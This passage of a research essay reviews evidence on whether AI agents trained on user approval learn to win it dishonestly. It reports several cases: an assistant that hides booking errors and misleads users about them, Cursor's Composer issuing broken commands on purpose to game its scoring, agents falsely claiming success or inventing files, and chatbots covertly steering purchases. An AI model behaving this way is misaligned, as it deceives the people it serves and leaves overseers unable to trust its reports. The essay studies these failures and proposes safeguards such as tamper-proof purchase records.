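Only some of this is manufactured approval. The traveller with the imaginary ticket approves because the assistant gave her a false belief. The woman with the handbag already wanted someone to agree with her, and the chatbot did. Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering", which they think better suits deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in what a person wants. Their experiment is therefore stronger evidence about false beliefs and flattery than about an agent that turns Dana into a racer over a spring.

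### Remedies that helped and backfired

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when safety data made up to three-quarters of the training examples. But it improved the models' scores on published tests of toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users and agree with them), so a developer who relied on those tests could have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

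Next, they had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a long list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best everywhere.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant instead learned to steer users away from booking. For the Bali trip, it now planned in its notes to suggest other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys. The filter missed much of this, even though its instructions said that users couldn't see the tool's messages and that hiding an error counted as deception. The tampering detector that Uesato and colleagues used as a penalty had failed in much the same way.

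Similar behaviour emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model. But all the models date from 2024, and every user was simulated.

### Ratings from real users

Meta has since tried something similar with users of its public chatbot, who can put a heart on a reply and do so for about one reply in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety to train a much larger Llama model. They compared three versions in live use, each on at least a million prompts.

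| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often send a heart as a conversation ends, and the model learned to end conversations. In the most extreme cases, it said goodbye in every reply to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A shopping agent with the same habit would be less likely to ask Dana how much cushioning is worth to her. Approval rose while the measured quality of the help fell, even though the goodbyes deceived nobody.

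The software company Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on how users respond to its work, and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this training made the agent's edits more likely to stay in users' code, a measure similar to a keep rate. The training also taught the agent two tricks. On tasks it was likely to fail, it issued a broken command on purpose, because the developers were leaving cases with broken commands out of training. It also put off risky edits by asking questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed both tricks and changed the scoring.

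Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get something done. That is plausible for code, because users can see whether it runs. It is less reassuring for purchases, because a buyer whose new shoes work well may not notice that they cost $70 more than they had to.

The best-known incident involved GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update and began withdrawing it within days because the model was flattering users, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

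Users' approval helped to shape the update and also influenced the decision to release it. A small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI, which had no test for sycophancy in its release process, sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. However, the company described its diagnosis as an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

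OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This moves towards hindsight approval, but a user who has grown used to flattery may stay satisfied.

### Whether approval training is to blame

Some of a chatbot's flattery predates its training on ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through every saved version of models whose whole training process is public. It attributes most of the sycophancy to two earlier stages, in which a model learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers. Other evidence is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes one study that found sycophancy in models at the text-prediction stage and a later check that did not find it in OpenAI's models at that stage. It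 also describes an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It proves that training on preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's highest-scoring answers. Suppose a fifth of a model's answers flatter the user. If half of its top-scoring answers do, training will make flattery more common, but if only a tenth do, training should make it rarer. Sycophancy therefore originates in earlier stages of training, and raters' preferences determine whether it increases. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the simulated raters' instructions made harmful answers score well, so this condition held more or less by design.

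### How users rated advice they came to regret

Anthropic's records give some idea of what real users reward. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" users by giving them false beliefs, making moral judgements for them, or taking over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. In the last case, for example, a chatbot might write someone's messages to a partner word for word.

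To protect privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. A larger model rated each kind of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. Severe risks were rare. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

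To measure approval, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs up than average.

When users seemed to have been harmed, ratings differed with the kind of harm. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values got far fewer thumbs up than average. Some of these users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, with remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". But conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still got more thumbs up than average. Some of these users had ended relationships or lost money because of their false beliefs, and most went on believing them.

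This fits both the case for hindsight and the main objection to it. Users' approval fell when they recognised that following the advice had been a mistake, but stayed high when they still held the false belief.

However, the first half of that result is partly circular, because the classifier recognised regretted actions largely by what users said about them. Someone who has just told a chatbot "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to give it a thumbs up. Users who regretted the advice privately, or never came back, would not appear in that group.

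Automatic classification also examines only one conversation at a time, so it can't establish what a user really values or what she did afterwards. It can't show that the risky replies caused the higher ratings, because people who come for reassurance may be more generous raters, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more restrained reply.

Its accuracy is also hard to judge. More than 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every grade except severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

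Companies don't have to train chatbots directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though. The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each and selected those that the reward model scored highest. Stricter selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so the reward model neither favoured them, as users seemed to, nor screened them out.

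### From chatbots to buying agents

There is good evidence that a model can shape the approval it receives. Meta's live test showed this with real users. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, buyers at first rated a misleading assistant as highly as a more truthful one. Most of this evidence concerns immediate approval. The best evidence here on approval that lasts after people have acted comes from the group of Claude users who kept their false beliefs, and it is only observational.

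There is good evidence that training rewards such behaviour when ratings feed directly into it and raters either can't see the failure or prefer a pleasant answer. The evidence is weaker for RLHF in general, because much sycophancy comes from earlier stages of training and other reward signals can limit it.

None of these studies followed a buying agent trained on its owners' ratings, so the claim that deployed buying agents manufacture their owners' approval is so far an extrapolation. Composer is the nearest deployed case, but it exploited gaps in the scoring rather than changing anyone's mind. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* that 14 of 15 models pushed a product when a company secretly told them to (GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever did), but those models were obeying an instruction.

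Newer agents do give false reports of their own work, but there is no sign that approval training is the cause. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that carry out tasks in simulated personal apps. Agents that announce when they have finished claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 popular models broken tools and mismatched sources. The models typically concealed the problem by guessing results or inventing files, and changing the instructions helped only a little.

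*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) has more encouraging results. Its agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10–25% of cases, but adding one sentence about how to report a failure cut this rate roughly tenfold. When the system stated plainly that a tool had failed, the agents reported it honestly. The booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiment also received plain error messages, but it learned to hide them because users gave it better ratings when it did. Clearer error messages may therefore be enough for an agent that is only guessing, but they won't remove the incentive to hide failures when training rewards an agent for keeping its owner happy.

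## Buyers steered by a chatbot who kept what they chose

Most of the training experiments used simulated users, who gave up nothing by approving. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied 2,012 real people. Each person chose an e-book, some with help from a chatbot secretly instructed to promote certain titles, and then decided whether to keep the book or take $1 instead. Buyers who had talked to a promoting chatbot kept their books about as often as buyers who had used an ordinary search page.

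### Five ways to shop for a book

The participants lived in the United States and regularly read e-books. They browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, which the researchers had taken from lists of the best recent books on Goodreads, a site where readers rate what they read. Prices ran from $2.99 to $10 and averaged $7.40. In every session, software picked a fifth of the books on display at random and treated them as sponsored, although no publisher had paid for this. About 400 people shopped in each of five ways:

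- Search: a results page listed ten books, with two sponsored ones at the top and nothing to mark them.
- Chat with placement: a chatbot showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and the catalogue's own description of each.
- Chat with persuasion: the chatbot wrote the descriptions itself, with instructions to push people strongly towards the sponsored book and never mention sponsorship.
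- Persuasion with labels: the chatbot pushed just as hard, but participants read a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
- Concealed persuasion: the chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored book so subtly that nobody would notice.

The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the choice of model made no significant difference. The researchers ran the labelled and concealed versions in February 2026, about two weeks after the other three, so comparisons between the two batches are slightly less reliable.

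The researchers measured whether each participant picked a sponsored book, the keep rate (the share of people who kept their book when they could have had $1 instead), and detection accuracy. To measure detection accuracy, they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, which books it favoured. A participant's score was the share of those books that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

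| Way of shopping | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Kept the book | Change in keep rate after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

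### What moved the choices

A random draw decided which books to promote, so the sponsored ones were on average as good, as cheap and as relevant as the rest. In an ordinary shop, by contrast, a recommended product may sell well because it is good. If promotion had no effect, people would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. With the search page they did so 22.4% of the time, which is close enough that the difference could be chance. With the persuading chatbot they did so 61.2% of the time, which means that at least 41 of every 100 participants picked a sponsored book because of the chatbot and would otherwise have picked something else. That is about two-thirds of those who picked a sponsored book.

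Switching from a search page to placement in a chatbot raised the figure only slightly, to 26.8%. The larger increase came from instructing the chatbot to persuade.

The chatbots praised the sponsored books lavishly, but how they described the other four better predicted their success at steering buyers. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't vary these tactics. The chatbots added caveats to the other books or gave them a flat line or two, and their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Outright false praise was rare. As with the dishwasher in the RLHS study, the buyer would be unlikely to find out later that she had been steered, because the chatbot had played down books she never opened.

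Only 22% of the participants the chatbot tried to persuade reported any bias, though those who did could usually name the books it favored. When the chatbot concealed its persuasion, it was less persuasive, but detection accuracy fell by almost half. In that group, 15% reported any bias, hardly more than the 12% who reported it on the search page.

Labels roughly doubled detection accuracy, but more than half of the people shown them still chose a sponsored book. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% could be chance, since the margin of error runs from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise. Labels may help somewhat, but they clearly don't bring the share back to anywhere near 20%. The 35.1% accuracy doesn't measure how many people noticed the labels, because the question was about bias, and someone could read "Sponsored" on a book and still think the chatbot's advice about it was fair. Some chatbots encouraged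 this by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

Offering buyers cash to give up a purchase tests their approval better than a survey does, because they have to turn down money to keep it. Participants rated their likelihood of reading their book within a month at 4.2 to 4.4 out of 5 on average, yet about two-thirds gave it up for $1. The researchers settled on $1 because almost everyone in a pilot had given up their book for $2.

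Keep rates ranged from 30.3% to 38.7%, and no two groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Confidence that the book was a good fit hardly varied either. People rated the overall experience higher with a chatbot than with the search page, but rated the persuading chatbot no lower than the one that only placed sponsored books first.

Suppose half of a group of buyers used the search page and half talked to the persuading chatbot. If one of them kept the book, the chance that this buyer talked to the chatbot rises from 50% to about 53%, so an observer learns almost nothing about whether anyone steered the purchase.

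Keep rates may even make the steered purchases look better than the others. Together, the three persuasion groups kept 38.2% of their books, against 31.7% for the two groups without persuasion. That gap would be statistically significant on a simple test, but nobody planned the comparison in advance, and two of the three persuasion groups came from the later batch. The gap is what one would expect if the sales talk that changed people's choices also made them value the book more.

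But the absence of a significant difference doesn't show that steered buyers were equally content. The results are compatible with a keep rate anywhere from 4.7 points lower to 13.8 points higher under persuasion than under search. The persuasion group also includes many people whose choice the chatbot never changed. If it changed the choices of 41 in 100 and the others kept their books at the same rate as search users, a 4.7-point fall across the group would mean a fall of about 11 points, from 33% to 22%, among those it steered. The experiment might have missed a fall that large.

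### After the researchers told them

The researchers then explained what the study was about, told participants which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The keep rate fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which could be chance, and by about 5 points in each persuasion group.

The five-point drop understates the reaction, because only people who had kept their book could now give it up. In the main persuasion group, 152 of 404 people had kept theirs. Of these, 26 (about one in six) withdrew their approval by switching to the cash. Another 5 people switched from the cash to the book, so the number of keepers fell by about a seventh. On the search page, 10 of 133 keepers (about one in thirteen) switched to the cash, and 5 people switched from the cash to the book.

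Some of the 152 had picked unsponsored books and had less reason to mind. If the 152 chose sponsored books as often as the rest of their group, about 93 of them had one. Even if all 26 who switched were among those 93, nearly three-quarters of the 93 did not switch.

A change of mind after disclosure is better evidence of steering than the original decision. The search and persuasion groups were almost equal in size, but 26 of the 36 people who switched to cash (72%) came from the persuasion group. Still, most people in that group who had kept a book never switched. Once everyone knew the facts, the keep rates were 31.8% for search and 32.4% for persuasion, so an observer who collected only these fully informed decisions could not have told the two groups apart.

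It is also unclear what the people who switched were reacting to. The keep rate fell by 3.2 points among people whose chatbot had only placed sponsored books first, although placement had barely affected their choices. It fell by 5.2 points under persuasion, but the 2-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 3 points. In the labelled group it fell by 5.0 points, even though those people had known about the sponsorship all along. Salvi and colleagues interpret the falls as reactance, or resistance to what feels like manipulation. Dana might likewise return a good pair of shoes because she disliked how her agent talked her into them. Her complaint would be fair, but it wouldn't show that the shoes were wrong for her.

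### Whether the steered buyers lost anything

Salvi and colleagues think that the chatbots produced "genuine conviction". They argue that participants who had merely given in to pressure would have traded their books for cash as soon as someone offered it. One could go further and say that the participants lost very little. The books came from lists of readers' favourites, and the software had searched for titles that matched each request. A reader who gets one well-liked thriller instead of another may be just as happy. On this view, there was hardly any harm for the keep rate to detect.

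The experiment can't rule this out, since nobody measured independently how well each book suited its buyer. But sponsored books being as good as the others on average doesn't show that steering was harmless. Left alone, a reader picks the book that appeals to her most from the five on offer, and steering replaces it with one drawn at random. Suppose her favourite is worth $1.80 to her and the sponsored book $1.20. She would keep either book rather than take a dollar, so the keep rate wouldn't reflect the 60 cents she lost.

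Real sellers also don't choose what to promote at random. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested a case in which the promoted product could be worse beyond dispute. Participants put a fixed sum into an index fund in each of six periods and chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final value. The other charged 6 units and took 3%. If x is the sum invested each time, the final values are in the ratio

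(x − 2) × 0.91 to (x − 6) × 0.97.

For someone investing 100 units, that is 89.2 for the first fund and 91.2 for the second, so the second pays about 2% more however the index moves. For someone investing less than about 67 units, the first fund is always better.

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. With a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini that was told to promote the worse fund, only 34.4% did. In another version, investors knew that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank's bonus depended on which fund they chose, but this warning didn't help, and 35.2% chose the better fund. When the chatbot promoted the better fund instead, about nine in ten investors chose it.

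The investors who followed the bad advice made less money than they would have in the better fund, but they might not have noticed. The index rose by 18% per period on average, so even the worse fund would usually make a profit.

In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, while others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products. People who used a chatbot spent more, and those with the steering version spent over a euro more on average. Their purchases had no better customer ratings.

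Approval suffered a little in that experiment, because people who used a chatbot trusted it less and found the task harder than people who searched. But they still spent more and didn't detect the steering. Zac and Gal describe the lower trust as common to chatbot users, so it doesn't distinguish those whose chatbot was steering them to spend more.

### Returns over a year

The best evidence for the reassuring view comes from real purchases. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, studied randomised trials of AI tools on a large international shopping site in 2023 and 2024. They measured how many orders customers returned within a year and what share of customers' ratings were four or five stars.

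A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%, compared with an automatic message that no help was available. Returns didn't change significantly, and the share of good ratings rose by 4.5%, which may be due to chance. AI-written product descriptions raised sales by 2.1% and cut returns by 3.9%. Among customers in the trial of AI-written marketing messages, returns fell by 11.4%. If the tools had mainly talked people into buying things they didn't want, returns would probably have risen.

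This is reassuring about AI sales tools in general, but less so about an agent that pushes a worse product. None of the trials set out to promote inferior goods, and Fang and colleagues can't separate the effect of better information from that of more persuasive writing. They also warn that people may keep things they dislike because returning them is a nuisance. That seems likely here, since the average buyer spent only about $12 to $27. The return figures also cover only customers who bought something, and the tools changed who bought, so the groups were no longer strictly comparable.

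A clear description can reduce returns by helping people order the right size, but a flattering one may also reduce them by leaving people happier with the wrong product. In the RLHS study, the misleading assistant could be identified from returns, but the researchers told buyers whether the product met their needs.

### From choosing a book to delegating a purchase

The e-book experiment is the closest of these to a test of later approval, but its participants had very little hindsight. The whole session took about 11 minutes, and they chose between the book and the cash before reading a page. In effect they gave immediate approval with a small price attached. The disclosure taught them how the chatbot had sold them the book, but they learned nothing more about the book itself. (They never received the e-books. After collecting the data, the researchers found that they couldn't deliver them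 and paid out the retail price instead. Nobody knew this at the time, so it didn't affect the decisions.)

The stakes were also low. A poor choice wasted some of the participants' reading time, and most of them valued the book at less than a dollar. Someone deciding whether to keep a $180 pair of shoes has more reason to think again, and might check what else was on sale. Salvi and colleagues also point out that they studied one kind of product in a single session, whereas repeated dealings with an agent could build trust or suspicion.

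The chatbot's influence ended when the buyer chose, whereas Dana's agent could respond if she learned something unwelcome about the purchase. Nobody in this experiment tried to dissuade the 26 people who switched to cash, so it doesn't show how many of them a persuasive agent could have talked out of switching.

Another difference could help the owner. Every participant made the final choice, and people may stand by a book partly because they picked it themselves. When an agent has bought the shoes, Dana has no decision of her own to defend, so she may find it easier to call them a mistake. It is uncertain how much this protects her, because people in choice blindness experiments have defended choices they never made.

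## People who defend choices they did not make

The chatbots in the e-book experiment had to praise some books and play down others to change what people bought, and this persuasion barely showed in the keep rate. An agent may be able to win approval without any sales talk. Psychologists have found that when people are handed something they rejected a moment earlier as if they had chosen it, they often accept it and explain why they prefer it, an effect called choice blindness.

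### Swapped faces and swapped jam

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but three times per person used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. People immediately noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%). Including people who said afterwards that something had seemed wrong raises the detection rate to no more than 26%.

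Some participants explained their choice by a feature that only the substituted face had, so it can't have been their original reason. Others cited a feature that only the first face had, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found them as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Dana might therefore explain fluently why she likes her shoes whether or not she chose them.

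Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, tried the same thing with 180 shoppers at a tasting stand in a Swedish supermarket. Each shopper compared two jams and two teas, picked a favourite from each pair, then tried the favourite again and explained the choice. Each jar opened at both ends and held a different product at each end, so the experimenter could swap the samples by turning the jars over. Each shopper had either the jams or the teas swapped, but not both.

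Shoppers detected about a third of the swaps, 33.3% for jam and 32.2% for tea. This count is generous because it includes people who only remarked that the second taste or smell seemed different, and people who claimed afterward to have noticed. About 14% objected immediately. Even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple jam and bitter grapefruit, fewer than half noticed in any of these ways.

Half the shoppers knew that they would take home the product they chose. These shoppers detected fewer tea swaps than the others did (19.6% compared with 46.3%), and the two groups' detection rates for jam did not differ significantly.

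Hall and colleagues accept that choice blindness has limits, since everyone would notice a different spouse at the altar. Dana would notice if sandals arrived, but she might not notice last year's version of the shoe she picked, or one with slightly less cushioning. A swap would have been easier to spot if the jars had shown brand names or prices. But Hall and colleagues mention an experiment, unpublished at the time, in which people chose between products from written lists of features, such as a laptop's price and battery life. The participants didn't notice when the researchers made extensive changes to the lists, which resemble an order history.

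### A false record can change the next choice

A shopper who accepts the wrong jam may simply not be paying attention, and her tastes may not change. To test this, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, repeated the experiment with photographs of faces and then had 40 people choose again from the same pairs, without swaps. When people had received the face they chose, they chose it again 93% of the time. After a swap, they returned to their original choice only 57% of the time overall, and 44% of the time when they hadn't noticed the swap, which means that after an unnoticed swap they chose the face they had first rejected more often than not.

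A second experiment tested whether they had just grown used to the substitute while explaining why they liked it. The researchers openly gave some people the photograph they had rejected to look at for ten seconds. These people later kept to their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% for people whose photograph had been swapped. Johansson and colleagues conclude that people's preferences change because they believe they made a certain choice, although the researchers couldn't separate the effect of this belief from that of explaining the choice aloud.

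Suppose Dana's agent shows her two pairs and she picks the one for $110, but the agent orders the $180 pair and records it as her choice. If she doesn't notice, she may approve of it in June and ask for something similar in September. Her request would be sincere, but the agent's false record would have helped cause it.

The change may fade. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar experiment that found no remaining change in ratings after two weeks. But its participants saw the false choice only once, while Dana would see hers every time she opened her order history.

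### Annotators who explained the wrong answer

Choice blindness also affects the kind of judgement that developers use in RLHF. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online annotators to compare 20 pairs of AI answers each. After an annotator chose, a new page sometimes displayed the chosen answer and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page displayed the rejected answer under a heading that called it the annotator's selection. Annotators failed to object in 91% of these 200 trials. Their explanations fell into four groups:

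| What the annotator wrote about | Share of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The answer they had really chosen | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| The substitute | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

One annotator had chosen an answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star. The answer substituted for it stated that Lucifer is a planet, and the annotator praised this substitute as specific and accurate.

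The 91% figure overstates how gullible people were. Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly defended the substitute, while over a third still described the original choice. Nine annotators never objected during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) also reports signs, including changes in pupil size, that people register some swaps without mentioning them. As Wu points out, unspoken doubts don't help a company that records only which answer won, because the wrong choice stays on record.

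The set-up made swaps hard to catch because annotators couldn't see the two answers side by side when they wrote their explanations. Their preferences may also have been weak, since they agreed with the existing labels for these answers only 56% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%.

An owner might delegate the review to another AI model, and some models can be misled about their own choices. Wu also falsely told fifteen language models that they had preferred the other answer. Nine almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. One model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52% when Wu removed its earlier reasoning from the conversation.

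### Does choosing something make people like it more?

Even without a swap, a choice may change how people value the options. In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate several household objects, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate them again. They rated the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower. Many later experiments found the same pattern. One common explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about giving up the rejected option's good points, and ease the discomfort by revising their opinions.

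In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen (2010) argued that these experiments would produce the pattern even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose Dana's ratings of shoes vary a little from day to day. On average she rates one pair 6 and another 4, but today she rates both 5. If she has to choose, she will probably take the pair she usually likes more. When she rates them again, her ratings will probably move back towards 6 and 4, which makes it look as if the choice changed her tastes when it only revealed them.

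Chen and Risen tested this with 80 students, who ranked fifteen art prints twice. Half the students chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and the chosen and rejected prints moved 2.20 places further apart. The other half chose only after the second ranking, yet the prints they would choose and reject had already moved 1.75 places further apart. The difference between the groups was not significant, so the act of choosing did not cause most of the movement. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that Chen and Risen's proof is wrong as stated, though it holds in a special case. The experimental result doesn't depend on the proof.

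One way to answer the objection is to make sure that a choice can't reveal preferences. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, had 21 people rate 80 holiday destinations from 1 to 6. The researchers then told participants that two destinations would flash on the screen too briefly to see, and asked them to press a button for the one they preferred. The screen actually showed only nonsense symbols. After each press, the computer displayed two destinations and marked one as the person's choice. People later rated the destinations they had "chosen" slightly higher than before, while their ratings of the others didn't change.

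Other studies measure how much ratings change without a choice, then test whether choosing adds to that change. *Neural correlates of cognitive dissonance and choice-induced preference change* (2010) reports that it does, in both people's ratings and their brain activity. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) also found an effect that was still present about three years later, although only nine of the people who had made their own choices took part in the follow-up.

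The effect that survives is small. Johansson and colleagues cite an average of about a quarter of a standard deviation across four studies designed to meet the objection. It may also be absent from some kinds of choice. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) had people choose between a lottery and an obviously better or worse one, so that chance determined whether they took or rejected the first. The 586 people in the analysis then made eight choices, for real money, between such lotteries and new ones. Those who had taken the original lotteries chose them 6.05 times on average, and those who had rejected them chose them 6.02 times.

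That is strong evidence against an effect on simple bets, but shoes may be different. The lotteries came with exact odds and prizes, so people didn't need to consult their past behaviour to work out what they liked, whereas Dana has no such figures for a shoe's cushioning.

### When someone else makes the choice

Dana's agent bought the $180 pair itself, so the closest comparison is with choices that people didn't make. In their 2010 study, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan told two further groups, of 19 and 20 people, that a computer would choose their destinations. People pressed a button to show which one it had picked, so they still had to pay attention. Their ratings of the computer's choices didn't rise. An analysis of all three groups together confirmed that the rise in ratings depended on who seemed to have chosen. The 2012 study also found no effect of a computer's choices, either straight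 away or years later.

This evidence suggests that an agent's purchase should distort an owner's later approval less than a purchase she made herself. But the studies used imaginary holidays that a computer picked at random, while a shopping agent buys real goods and claims to know its owner's tastes. Taya and colleagues also note that merely owning something can make people value it more, even if they never chose it, so ownership alone may lead Dana to overvalue the shoes.

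Using a product might correct some of this. Sharot and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which experience of the chosen option reduced people's inflated opinion of it, but their low opinion of the rejected option persisted. After three months of running, Dana could therefore judge her shoes fairly but still underrate the pair she rejected.

If the effect requires a sense of having chosen, an agent that tells its owner "you wanted this" may influence her approval more than the purchase itself does. This is an inference, because none of these experiments tested a shopping agent or such a message. It is plausible because owners often make part of the choice. Dana may have mentioned cushioning in a chat, or tapped a button to confirm an order her agent had prepared. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (2020) argues that people work out their reasons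 from the record of their past choices, even when that record is false. But Dana knows she delegated the shopping, whereas the people with the photographs had just made a choice themselves. A company could test the idea by labelling the same purchases "you chose this" for some owners and "your agent chose this" for others, then comparing keep rates.

A false record might also turn an owner against a good purchase. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through a wrong action, and that this too changed their later preferences.

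### What a purchase record would have to keep

Dana could notice a substitution only if her agent's purchase history kept her instruction in her own words, with its date. If the agent summarizes "decent running shoes" as "you asked for premium running shoes," it records its own interpretation, and she may later mistake that for what she wanted.

The history would also need to keep the options she saw, including those she or the agent rejected, with their prices and descriptions at the time. When Johansson and colleagues gave people back the photograph they had really chosen, so that they could rate it, the share of swaps detected rose from 11% to 20%. Many still didn't notice, so it would help to put the pair she picked next to the pair that arrived and highlight the differences. This comparison would also show her the facts about price and alternatives that matter where the law depends on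 what an owner knew when she approved a purchase.

Each entry should state who made the choice. Dana may have picked the shoes herself, confirmed the agent's recommendation, or learned of the purchase only when the parcel came. If the agent lists all of these under "your choices", she could come to feel that she chose shoes the agent picked. If the agent or the shop changes the order after she confirms it, the change should appear as a separate entry, with the original still visible.

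It also helps to keep Dana's reasons as she worded them before the product arrived. In Wu's experiment, over a third of the explanations annotators gave after a swap still described the answer they had really chosen, so a reviewer who compared each explanation with the answer shown could have caught swaps that the annotator missed. If Dana wrote in March that she wanted the pair with the wide toe box and the pair she received has a narrow one, someone else can spot the mismatch even if she doesn't.

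None of this would help if the agent could rewrite the history. The shop or the payment company could hold the original entries, and the agent's summaries could link to them. Dana still won't reread fifty entries a year, so someone independent of the agent could check a random few and show her any that don't match. Taya and colleagues found that people who had detected one swap were more likely to detect later ones, so showing her one substitution might make her check the rest more carefully.

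## Owners satisfied with worse deals in Anthropic's marketplace

An honest purchase history would show Dana what her agent paid and which offers it turned down, but not the price a better negotiator would have got. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings for their owners without asking them to approve any deal, and the company could compare the deals that stronger and weaker agents made for the same people.

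### Four markets for the same belongings

In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office volunteered to let Claude trade on their behalf for a week. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should negotiate. The researchers turned the answers into standing instructions for each person's agent and gave everyone a budget of $100. Afterwards, each participant received a gift card for $100 plus what they had earned, minus what they had spent.

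The agents traded on Slack, the office's messaging service. Software gave them turns at random, and an agent could use its turn to advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. Owners had no say once trading began. Anthropic does not recommend this arrangement for real use.

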